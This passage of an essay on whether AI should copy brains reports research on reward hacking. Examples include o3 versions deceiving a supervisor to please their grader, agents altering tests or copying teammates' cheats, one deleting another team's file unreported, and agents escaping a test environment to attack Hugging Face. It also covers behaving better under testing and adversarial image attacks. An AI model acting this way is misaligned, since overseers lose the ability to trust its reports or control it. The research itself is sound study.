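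Kokotajlo makes a suggestion that supports the same view, although he was writing about capability. An animal with a very able but blank brain would leave few offspring, because nothing would direct its abilities towards reproduction. He writes that perhaps most of the human brain's complexity, including its instincts and many of its specialised parts, exists to direct behaviour and adds nothing to capability. If so, the parts an engineer could leave out with the least loss of capability are the ones that give people their aims. He gives no measurements to support this. These aims are also the ones that helped our ancestors reproduce, and they include jealousy and group loyalty as well as affection for children.

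So there is a reason to copy biological minds more closely for alignment than for capability, but it depends on how little is known about what people value and how their brains produce those values. Every advance in understanding either one would weaken that reason.

### Bad behaviour, learning from evidence and hidden flaws

People often behave badly by their own standards. Someone who lies to a friend and regrets it has acted against his own values, and a close copy of him would reproduce the lie along with the regret. The specification is therefore nearer to what people would endorse after thinking about it than to how they behave, and no brain contains a finished version of that. Hayes and Ford mention a related worry in a footnote, that a superhuman intelligence might also have superhuman political ambition and be open to human moral temptation. They thought building one might be unwise.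 A copied person with far more power than anyone has held would be outside the conditions in which people have seen human decency work, much as the enlarged pigeon is outside the conditions in which its wing works.

The second reply is that a machine can learn what people value from what they say and do. People have written down an enormous number of judgements, usually with reasons, and a reader can learn from these that they disapprove of fraud without scanning their brains. A learner also doesn't choose at random among the 16.8 million value systems, because most are wildly irregular and human judgements have patterns. It could get nearly all of the remaining 24 situations right, but it might get the most important one wrong if its idea of a natural pattern differed from a person's.

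This reply is strong against the claim that only a copy could know what people value, but weaker on whether the system would act on that knowledge, since a successful fraudster usually understands honesty well. In people, understanding values and caring about them develop together in the same brain, though not reliably. A builder who works only from people's words and actions has to produce the caring some other way and then check that it is there.

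Flaws in a copied mind may be harder to detect than flaws in a wing. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced a third of the lift they expected, and they knew this as soon as they tested it in the wind, but a flaw in a copied mind may not show for years. If the flaw appears in a fraction $p$ of situations, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a flaw that appears once in 10,000 situations, a tester needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the system behaves better when it is being tested, the flaw may go undetected however many tests are run.

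Purpose-built AI can have hidden flaws too, so this objection counts against copying only if copied flaws are harder to notice. They probably are in one respect, because human judges will mistake a bias they share with the machine for good sense. But a copy might be easier to check in another respect, because people have long experience of how other people go wrong and have courts, audits and elections to deal with it. Nobody has comparable experience with minds of an unfamiliar design. Experience with people helps less when the copy is inexact, though, because a mind that is almost human could fail in ways that neither psychologists nor engineers would expect.

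### Three predictions about AI

The analogy with flight and the objections to it lead to different expectations about minds and values, and evidence about AI could support or refute those expectations.

1. For capability, principles will beat close copies. Systems that take an idea from the brain and implement it in whatever way suits computers should outperform systems that reproduce its circuits in detail, when both have the same data and computing power. The prediction would be in trouble if adding biological detail kept improving performance after engineers understood what the detail was for and had tried simpler ways of doing the same job.

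2. Copying form without function will bring little safety. Giving a program a part named after a brain region, or a human manner of speaking, should do no more for its aims than the deliberate typing errors did for the contest winner's intelligence. A fair test would compare otherwise identical systems with and without the feature, and ask whether the feature does in the machine what it does in the brain. Consistent gains in safety from features that don't would refute the prediction.

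3. Close copying will pay only where nobody understands the function and the copy's fidelity is high. Both conditions have to hold. Where people understand the function, they can build it more cheaply and leave out the flaws, and where fidelity is low, the copy may lack the very part that made the original trustworthy. Rough copies that turned out as safe as exact ones would count against this, and so would a purpose-built system that stayed reliably aligned in new situations although nobody could explain how people manage it.

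## What AI has taken from brains and from human behaviour

The history of neural networks is a rough test of the prediction that using biological principles will produce more capable systems than copying biology closely. Their builders have borrowed from the brain several times since the 1940s, and their published work usually shows what they took and what they left out.

### The simplified neuron

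In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a switch that turns on when enough of its inputs are on. They showed that networks of such switches can carry out logical operations. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt gave the connections strengths that a machine could adjust as it learned. The unit in today's networks is still close to this:

$$y = \varphi\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

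Here $x_i$ are the inputs, $w_i$ are the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\varphi$ is a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

A living neuron sends brief electrical pulses whose timing can matter, and its branches process signals before they reach the cell body. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London estimated how much of this a single unit of an artificial network leaves out by training networks to reproduce a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex. The networks needed five to eight layers of units to match the simulated neuron's output to the millisecond, so one unit is a very poor copy of one neuron. But networks of these units can write programs and prove theorems, so capability evidently doesn't depend on copying the cell in detail.

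### From cats' vision to image networks

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place. Others responded to an edge at that angle anywhere within a small region, and Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each of these collects signals from several cells of the first kind. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a program, the neocognitron, that alternated layers modelled on the two types of cell. Yann LeCun's team kept this layered design in a 1989 network that read handwritten postcodes, but trained it with a method that did not come from the research on cats.

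Convolutional networks also save weights by reusing the same ones across an image, which no brain can do. To look for a short edge in an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the program slides one filter of 5 by 5 weights across it. The filter fits in $24 \times 24 = 576$ positions but has only 25 weights. In a brain, each patch of cortex has its own synapses, so the same search would take $576 \times 25 = 14{,}400$ synapses. The designers kept the principle of looking for the same feature everywhere and then ignoring its exact position, but implemented it in a way that suits a computer.

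Copying the plan of the visual cortex paid off once computers were fast enough. In a 2012 contest that allowed five guesses per photograph, a convolutional network missed the right label for 15.3% of them, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Two years later, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained only to recognise objects also predicted the activity of cells high in a monkey's visual system. This is weaker evidence of convergence between brains and machines than the similarity between bats and radar, because the networks started with a plan taken from a visual cortex.

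### Reward and dopamine

Reinforcement learning began with the behaviour of animals, not their brain circuits. Psychologists had found that animals learn most from rewards they did not expect, and in the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this idea into an algorithm called temporal-difference learning. The program keeps an estimate $V$ of the reward that will follow from each state. After every step from a state $s$ to a new state $s'$, it computes an error

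$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received and $\gamma$ is a number, usually just below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. It then adjusts $V(s)$ in proportion to the error.

Suppose a light always comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, and set $\gamma$ to 1. At first the juice is unexpected and produces an error of 1. After learning, the light predicts the juice, so $V$ is 1 once the light is on. Nothing predicts the light, so the error of 1 now occurs when it comes on, and the juice produces an error of $1 - 1 = 0$. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is $-1$.

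Wolfram Schultz had recorded dopamine cells in monkeys that fired at the juice early in training and later fired at the signal that came before it. The cells paused when the juice didn't come. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published an explanation based on the temporal-difference learning algorithm. As with sonar, the engineering came before the biological explanation. The same happened in 2020, when Will Dabney and colleagues used an algorithm that predicts a range of possible rewards to explain why some dopamine cells in mice respond more "optimistically" than others.

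Dopamine signalling and reward learning in AI are among the best matches between a brain and a learning algorithm, but this similarity doesn't make AI systems safe. A system that learns from reward learns to get whatever the reward measures, and much of the bad behaviour in recent language models seems to come from reward-based training.

### Backpropagation, transformers and digital chips

LeCun used backpropagation, which nearly all large networks now depend on. After a wrong output, the computer works backwards from the last layer to the first and calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. This requires sending error signals back through the same weights that carried the original signals forward. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, and in the 1980s Francis Crick and others objected that the brain probably doesn't work like this.

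Engineers derived backpropagation from calculus, and neuroscientists later looked for a version the brain might use. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* describes one candidate, predictive coding, a theory in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and learns from the mismatch. Every connection can then use an error available nearby, and under certain assumptions the resulting changes approach those of backpropagation.

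The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is further from the brain. Its central operation, attention, is named after and loosely based on an idea from psychology. For each word or piece of a word, it calculates how relevant every earlier piece is and mixes in information accordingly. Each time the network applies attention to a whole text of 100,000 pieces, it makes about five billion of these comparisons. No human reader keeps 100,000 words available for exact comparison, but graphics chips do this kind of arithmetic very quickly, and that speed is a large part of the design's appeal.

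These systems also learn on a different schedule from people. Fellous and colleagues point out in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that a language model has only two timescales, a long, expensive pre-training followed by use, during which its weights stay fixed. People learn over seconds, hours and years, and sleep helps them store new memories with little damage to old ones.

Training also takes a lot of energy. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years, so the training used as much energy as about 370 brains use by adulthood. The comparison slightly favours the brain, because millions of people can use one trained model.

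### The Human Brain Project and neuromorphic chips

The Human Brain Project provides some evidence against close copying as the better route to capability, since it showed no sign of being one. The European Union backed the project from 2013 to 2023, at a total cost of about €600 million. Its first leader, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a human brain could be built in ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter of protest in 2014, partly because they thought a large simulation was premature. The project then changed its leadership and turned more towards brain atlases and shared computing tools.

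Markram's group in Switzerland published a simulation of a small piece of rat cortex in 2015, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. It reproduced some of the activity seen in living tissue, but it performed no task. The team inferred most of the connections from statistics and from where branches came close together, so the simulation did not copy any particular rat's wiring. It therefore provides little evidence about what an accurate copy would do. The project's main aims were to understand the brain and its diseases, so it is unfair to judge it only as AI.

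Neuromorphic chips copy the brain's hardware. Their circuits imitate neurons that send pulses, and use little power when idle. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million artificial neurons and ran on about 70 milliwatts. In 2021 Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed results from their own chip, Loihi. Ordinary neural networks gained little or nothing from it, while networks that relied on feedback and the timing of pulses were sometimes orders of magnitude faster and more energy-efficient. The chip helped more when the program running on it also shared more of the brain's features.

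Almost all large AI systems still run on conventional chips. This doesn't prove that neuromorphic chips are worse, because the industry has spent far more on graphics chips and their software. In 2020 Sara Hooker called this the hardware lottery, meaning that a research idea can succeed because it suits the machines people already have. Fellous and colleagues think neuromorphic chips could still let AI run on glasses and phones instead of computers that use a lot of power.

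### Does AI need more neuroscience?

Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, because the only agents that everyone agrees are intelligent have one. This is weak evidence, just as wings were not necessary for flight even though everything known to fly under its own power had them before people invented rockets. Their better argument is that acting in the world lets an agent learn the consequences of what it does. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* illustrates this with a language model that can write "This avocado is soft" but has never pressed one. It recommends separating the part of a system that predicts the world from the part that chooses actions.

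The same paper, from December 2025, also cited language models' failures on ARC-AGI-2, a test of inferring a rule from a few examples. That evidence was out of date within a year, because GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 95.8% on the test, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the company didn't reach that score by adopting the brain-like design the paper proposed.

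*When Planes Fly Better than Birds* argues that AI can do without the brain's details, as do the sceptics described in *Bridging Brains and Machines*. AI's record on capability supports this view. Even Fellous and colleagues accept that language models match or exceed people on diverse language tasks. The case for more neuroscience is stronger for energy use and lifelong learning, where brains are plainly ahead, although engineers could still meet those goals by other means. Safety is harder to judge from this record because the builders were mostly trying to improve performance. Testing whether brain-like features make AI safer requires experiments that add them and measure what changes.

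### Imitating people by predicting their words

Language models take much more from human behaviour than from brains. In pre-training, a model reads a text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, called a token. The training reduces the average of

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that the writer actually used. Take the sentence "He had read his sister's diary, and when she asked about it he went red." A model that gives "red" a probability of 2% has a loss of 3.9 at that word, and one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.5. To predict well in many sentences like this, a model needs to pick up that reading someone's diary is a breach of trust and that people blush when caught.

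The result is a broad knowledge of human norms. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between average human moral ratings of 464 short scenarios and the ratings given by a version of GPT-3.5. Some of the scenarios may have been in the model's training text, so the figure probably overstates the model's ability. Even so, the hope that a learner could use the pattern of people's judgements to predict their judgements of untested cases looks reasonable for ordinary situations.

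Training a language model to predict the next word rewards it equally whether that word is wise or foolish, so the model copies human faults too. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested this in 2021 with 817 questions that people often get wrong because of superstitions and popular myths. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models in a family were generally less truthful, because better imitation made them better at repeating misconceptions. Today's systems get further training that has reduced this problem, so they are no longer pure imitators.

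A pre-trained model can imitate many kinds of people. It can continue a swindler's letter as readily as a doctor's. Developers use post-training to make it behave consistently as a helpful assistant, which means choosing which of the many people in its training text it should resemble.

### How reward can pull a model away from people

*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves a model no longer faithful to the distribution of its training text. That is the purpose of it, since developers don't want an average of everything on the internet. A common version rewards good outputs but charges a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives to an output $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, the best possible result of this training is

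$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a programming task has a faulty test. The imitating model cheats once in 1,000 attempts, cheating earns a reward of 1, and honest work earns 0. The trained model would cheat in about 0.7% of attempts with $\beta = 0.5$ and in 96% with $\beta = 0.1$. Both cases start from the same model and differ only in how strongly training pulls it towards reward. Real training only approximates this formula, and some developers use a weak penalty or none.

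Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers have to design training tasks carefully, or the model may learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

### Models that side with their grader

A model can also learn to do whatever it expects the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, to reward. This is hard to detect when the model expects the grader to reward what its developers intend, because it then behaves just like a model that does what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

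The researchers generated thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers in which, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on versions with the preferences reversed. If the first copy used double quotation marks more often than the second, the model was following the grader's preferences rather than the leadership's. The team checked the method on three models that it had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users often appeared to favour the grader slightly.

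Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points during one run of reinforcement learning. The models' tendency to side with the grader increased during the run. Preferences between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone.

The team then tried honesty. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish:

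| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one selected example, the late version recalled that leadership regarded a broken commitment as a serious failure, but wrote that it would deceive the supervisor and did so. Although next-word training on the documents had taught it what leadership wanted, it acted on what it thought the grader wanted.

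Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by altering the tests. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the cheating version.

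The o3 results come from a single run without safety training, and mostly from short coding tasks, so they don't describe the o3 that the public used. The earliest version had already been through some reinforcement learning, so the study shows the effect of further reinforcement learning but includes no purely imitative model for comparison.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent here is a language model that plans and uses software tools. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example in which an agent had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a file that another team was using and finished without reporting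 it. These are eight of the 20 models:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The gap between top and bottom is far too large to be chance. All of these models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, yet one cheated nearly 80 times as often as another, which counts against the idea that imitating people determines how a model behaves.

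The rates also depend heavily on the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in hacking exercises by Britain's AI Security Institute, with 475 runs for each model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, and the lowest rate was zero.

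According to CyberScoop, the British researchers found no link between cheating and capability, and suspected that training and alignment techniques were the cause. When a user challenged the models about breaking the rules, they said in less than half of cases that it was wrong. That is a poor result for systems trained on so much writing about honesty, though people who cheat also make excuses.

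### Cheating that spreads between agents

Language models keep imitating after training, because they also pick up patterns from the text they are given. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when that text includes other agents' cheating. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but its instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

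When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also linked agents into networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was only 12%. On the networks' next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

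Vaid compares this to human conformity, which would make it a fault inherited from humans. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people who heard a group give an obviously wrong answer went along with it about a third of the time. But some of Vaid's results fit other explanations. When agents who saw no teammate's work were told in one sentence that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, the number who cheated rose from 4 to 30 of 68. Agents working alone also cheated more after seeing a working cheat, and telling them that it came from a teammate made no difference. The agents may have been responding more to permission, or to a method that worked, than to the presence of teammates.

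The effect is not universal either. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models copy cheats most may depend on the setting.

Something similar has happened outside such experiments. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the scorer of a hacking test. The agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

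### Separating imitation from the rest of training

These observations show that a system won't necessarily behave decently just because it has learned from a lot of human writing. They also suggest that imitation followed by later training can produce reliable behaviour, since some models followed the rules almost every time. They can't show how much of that reliability came from imitation, because the models also differ in training text, size, post-training and safeguards, and their developers publish few of the details.

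Reinforcement learning isn't necessarily the only cause of cheating either, because people cheat and write about it, so a model trained only to imitate people would sometimes cheat too. Gray Swan's published scores include no human comparison, so we can't tell whether an 8% rate is worse than the rate for a group of hurried contractors would be.

A cleaner test would take one model just before reinforcement learning, train copies of it with different amounts of reward and different penalties for moving away from human text, and give the original and the copies the same tasks. The original would be the hardest to score. With only pre-training, it may continue the description of a task instead of carrying it out, and it would then look honest only because it never got far enough to cheat.

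## Experiments on whether brain-like systems are safer

Researchers have tested several brain-like features in controlled experiments, comparing networks with each feature to networks without it. Most of these experiments are on vision, because scientists have many recordings from animals looking at pictures and can easily count how often a network gets a picture wrong.

### The NeuroAI roadmap

Mineault and colleagues evaluate eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. Most address robustness, specification or assurance. The researchers label the others "simulation" because these approaches would copy a mind together with all the properties that make it safe.

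| Proposal | Safety problem |
|---|---|
| Copy how the senses represent the world | Robustness |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Robustness, specification |
| Train AI in stages that mirror evolution | Specification |
| Infer what the brain's own learning aims at, including its social instincts | Specification |
| Use neuroscience's methods to look inside AI | Assurance |
| Build better models of human thinking | Assurance, simulation |
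| Model a brain and body from recordings and behaviour | Simulation |
| Model a brain in biophysical detail, using a connectome | Simulation |

Researchers have tested the first two proposals most directly, by adding something from a brain to an AI system and measuring the result.

Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that many of the proposals exist mainly in white papers, blog posts and short presentations, and that there is no good theory of when a brain's robustness will carry over to a network. Data are also scarce. The number of neurons that scientists can record at once with electrodes doubles about every 5.2 years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months, so computing power grows at least 75-fold in the time recordings take to double. They also acknowledge that most of the vision studies they survey compare a brain-trained network with an undefended one,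 rather than one with the best ordinary defence.

### Images altered to fool a network

Mineault and colleagues show a photograph of a chihuahua that a standard network confidently labels "microwave" after a change too small for a person to see. To find such a change, an attacker looks for the alteration $\delta$ to an image $x$ that makes the network's error $L$ as large as possible:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

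Here $f$ is the network, $y$ is the right label and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. Pixels usually have 256 levels of brightness, numbered 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels. A common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps that each increase the error, and returns to the limit whenever a step goes past it.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network while it is learning and teach it the right labels for the altered images. This needs no brain data, but it takes a lot of computing and usually makes the network less accurate on normal images. Mineault and colleagues report that the most robust networks for two standard sets of small pictures took about as much computing to train as GPT-3.5, and still did worse than people. Brains are therefore an obvious place to look for a defence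 that needs less computing.

Similar attacks work on language models and on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. They are also indirectly relevant to a system's aims, because a system graded by a neural network would gain less from cheating if the grader were harder to fool. But the vision experiments tested networks that name objects rather than judge behaviour.

### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

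In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues replaced the first layer of an image network with a model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the parts of this front end. Fixed filters, with sizes and orientations drawn from measurements of real neurons, respond to edges. Their outputs pass through units modelled on the simple and complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel described. The front end then adds random noise that grows with the strength of the response, as it does in living neurons. The later layers are ordinary and learn in the usual way. According to Mineault and colleagues, the front end raised one network's accuracy on photographs altered to fool it by 37.1 percentage points.

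Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, found that the attack in the 2020 comparison had a sixteenth of the standard strength. They repeated the test at an attack strength of 8/255 on small pictures in ten categories. They also built a front end without monkey data, using random noise and wavelets, a mathematical tool that breaks an image into patterns of different sizes.

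| Network | Normal images | PGD attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |
| Wavelets, more noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelets, less noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |

AutoAttack combines four attacks and is normally harder to resist than PGD alone, but all three networks with built-in noise did better against it, probably because the noise interfered with the attack. A real attacker would use whichever method worked best, so the lower of the two scores is the better guide. By that measure, the V1 front end got 9.5% right, about the same as guessing. An undefended network got 0%, so copying V1 had some effect, but adversarial training (26.2%) and wavelets (20.7% or 24.8%) did much better without brain data.

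Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, had to drop all seven networks with V1 front ends from a larger comparison because AutoAttack would not run on them. The front ends changed or hid the gradient, which an attacker uses to find changes that increase the error. Hoak and colleagues suggest that this made the earlier results look better than they were. Among the remaining 118 networks, average similarity to recordings from the visual cortex explained at most 13% of the differences in robustness, while performance on engineering tests, such as recognising distorted pictures, explained up to 27%. These are correlations across finished networks, and the attacks were weak, limited to changes of one brightness level or less.

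Brain-like networks may have an advantage in ordinary conditions such as fog, which a self-driving car probably encounters more often than deliberate attacks. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) reports that they cope well with fog and changes of contrast, where adversarially trained networks do extremely poorly.

### Networks trained to match neural recordings

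Other researchers leave the network's structure alone and train its activity to resemble a brain's. They show the same pictures to an animal and to the network, and work out which pairs of pictures produce similar activity in each. The network's training then minimises a combined error such as

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{match}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error in naming objects, $L_{\text{match}}$ is the difference between the two patterns of similarity, and $\beta$ sets how much the match counts.

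*Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019) used recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Mineault and colleagues report that the data covered about 8,000 neurons' responses to 5,100 pictures, and that the gain was 22.5 percentage points on images with random noise. They also list a 2022 experiment in which matching 188 neurons from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, added 20.9 points under attacks that changed no pixel by more than about a quarter of a brightness level. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models with human EEG* (2024) used recordings from electrodes on people's scalps and found the gains its title describes.

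Training a network on brain data can make it more robust even if the brain's information isn't the cause, because any extra demand during training can stop a network from relying on fragile details. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses networks that can separate these explanations. They come from an earlier experiment, *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which trained each network to match one of seven areas of the human visual system, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Networks became steadily more robust to attack as the area they matched moved from V1 to later areas. Networks trained to match random signals, or brain responses to the wrong pictures, did not show these gains. This is the best evidence so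 far that something specific in human brain data helps.

Shao and colleagues then tried to find out what it was. The networks that matched later areas relied more on a middle range of detail, coarser than fine texture but finer than broad outlines, which people also need for recognising objects. The more a network relied on this range, the more robust it tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.98. To test whether this reliance was the cause, Shao and colleagues trained new networks on pictures with everything outside the range scrambled. These networks did rely on the range more, but they were less robust than ordinary ones, so an engineer who had taken the correlation as a design principle would have made the network worse. Favouring coarse detail helped only slightly, and *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) had found that training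 on coarse detail alone gave no resistance to a 20-step PGD attack.

The benefit of real recordings also depends on the training method. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, trained a small network to match monkeys' V1, V4 (an intermediate area) and inferior temporal cortex together, and tested it on 19 kinds of image damage, such as blur and compression. Of the three ways they tried of measuring the match, one made the network more robust to four kinds of damage, another to two, and the third to none. Scrambling the monkey data made no difference to the method that helped with two, so that method evidently was not using the information in the data. Scrambling mildly affected the method that helped with four.

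None of this shows that matching a brain is better than adversarial training. Mineault and colleagues compared the two in a simulation, using a robust network in place of the brain. They trained student networks on a simple digit-recognition task and then attacked them. With little training data, a student that learned only from the robust network's answers got 45% right, one that also matched that network's internal activity got 62%, and one with adversarial training got 68%. Combining matching with adversarial training added at most one point to adversarial training alone, a gain that developers could get by roughly doubling the computing.

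The simulation also favoured matching, because the student had the same design as its teacher and the researchers could read every unit without error. When they added noise in a harder task, the benefit of matching shrank and eventually disappeared. Real recordings from brains, by contrast, are noisy and cover a tiny fraction of the brain.

### Robust networks that do not resemble brains

If robustness came from seeing as brains do, making a network robust by ordinary means should also make it more brain-like. The evidence for this is mixed. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency preference and predictivity* reports this effect for V1. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* compared many networks and found that resistance to attack was the only measure of robustness that predicted how well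 they reproduced neural responses. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with monkeys' later visual areas and found that the networks had become less similar to ordinary networks but no more similar to monkeys. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that robust networks don't necessarily sort objects as people do.

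The title of a 2022 study, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, suggests that the brain may be no more robust than the best networks, at least at the level of single neurons. People still resist these attacks better than networks do, so their robustness may depend on how the brain combines signals from many neurons. If so, matching recordings from a few hundred neurons could easily miss it.

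### Matching human judgements of similarity

Asking people questions is much cheaper than recording from their brains. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, started from people's judgements about which pictures are alike. In a common form of the task, a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out, which shows that the other two seem most alike. If a model assigns similarities $S_{ab}$, $S_{ac}$ and $S_{bc}$ to the three pairs, its probability of choosing $a$ and $b$ as the most similar pair is

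$$p_{ab}=\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ab}}+e^{S_{ac}}+e^{S_{bc}}}$$

Suppose a model gives a dog and a wolf a similarity score of 3, and gives each of them a score of 1 with a car. It would then pair the dog with the wolf about 79% of the time. Training raises this percentage if people choose that pair more often than that.

Muttenthaler and colleagues used a form of behavioural imitation to fine-tune vision models. There are too few human judgements to retrain a large vision model directly, so they trained a teacher model on them, used it to generate a much larger set of human-like judgements, and fine-tuned other models on that set. According to Mineault and colleagues, the fine-tuned models matched human judgements more closely, learned new categories from fewer examples, and performed better on pictures unlike those in their training data.

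It is less clear how much of the agreement with people requires human judgements. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that removing fine detail from images, which requires no human data, also makes models behave more like people. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports a gain from letting a model's comparisons depend on context. Neither result shows that these changes would bring the other benefits that Muttenthaler's group found.

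Human-like behaviour isn't a defence against attackers either. In the comparison by Hoak and colleagues, systems that scored higher on tests of human-like behaviour were often less robust once the attacks got stronger. Those tests did not use Muttenthaler's judgements, however, and Mineault and colleagues describe a better result with a different kind of human data. People clicked on the parts of a picture they considered important, and networks trained to attend to those parts relied less on fragile details and were more resistant to one type of attack.

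Human-like similarity judgements could make it easier to specify what a robot should do. Someone who tells a robot to keep the animals in a house safe means the snake as well as the dog, and a robot that groups things as people do is more likely to understand this. But a robot that classes the snake as an animal may still not try to protect it.

### Fine-tuning on brain recordings

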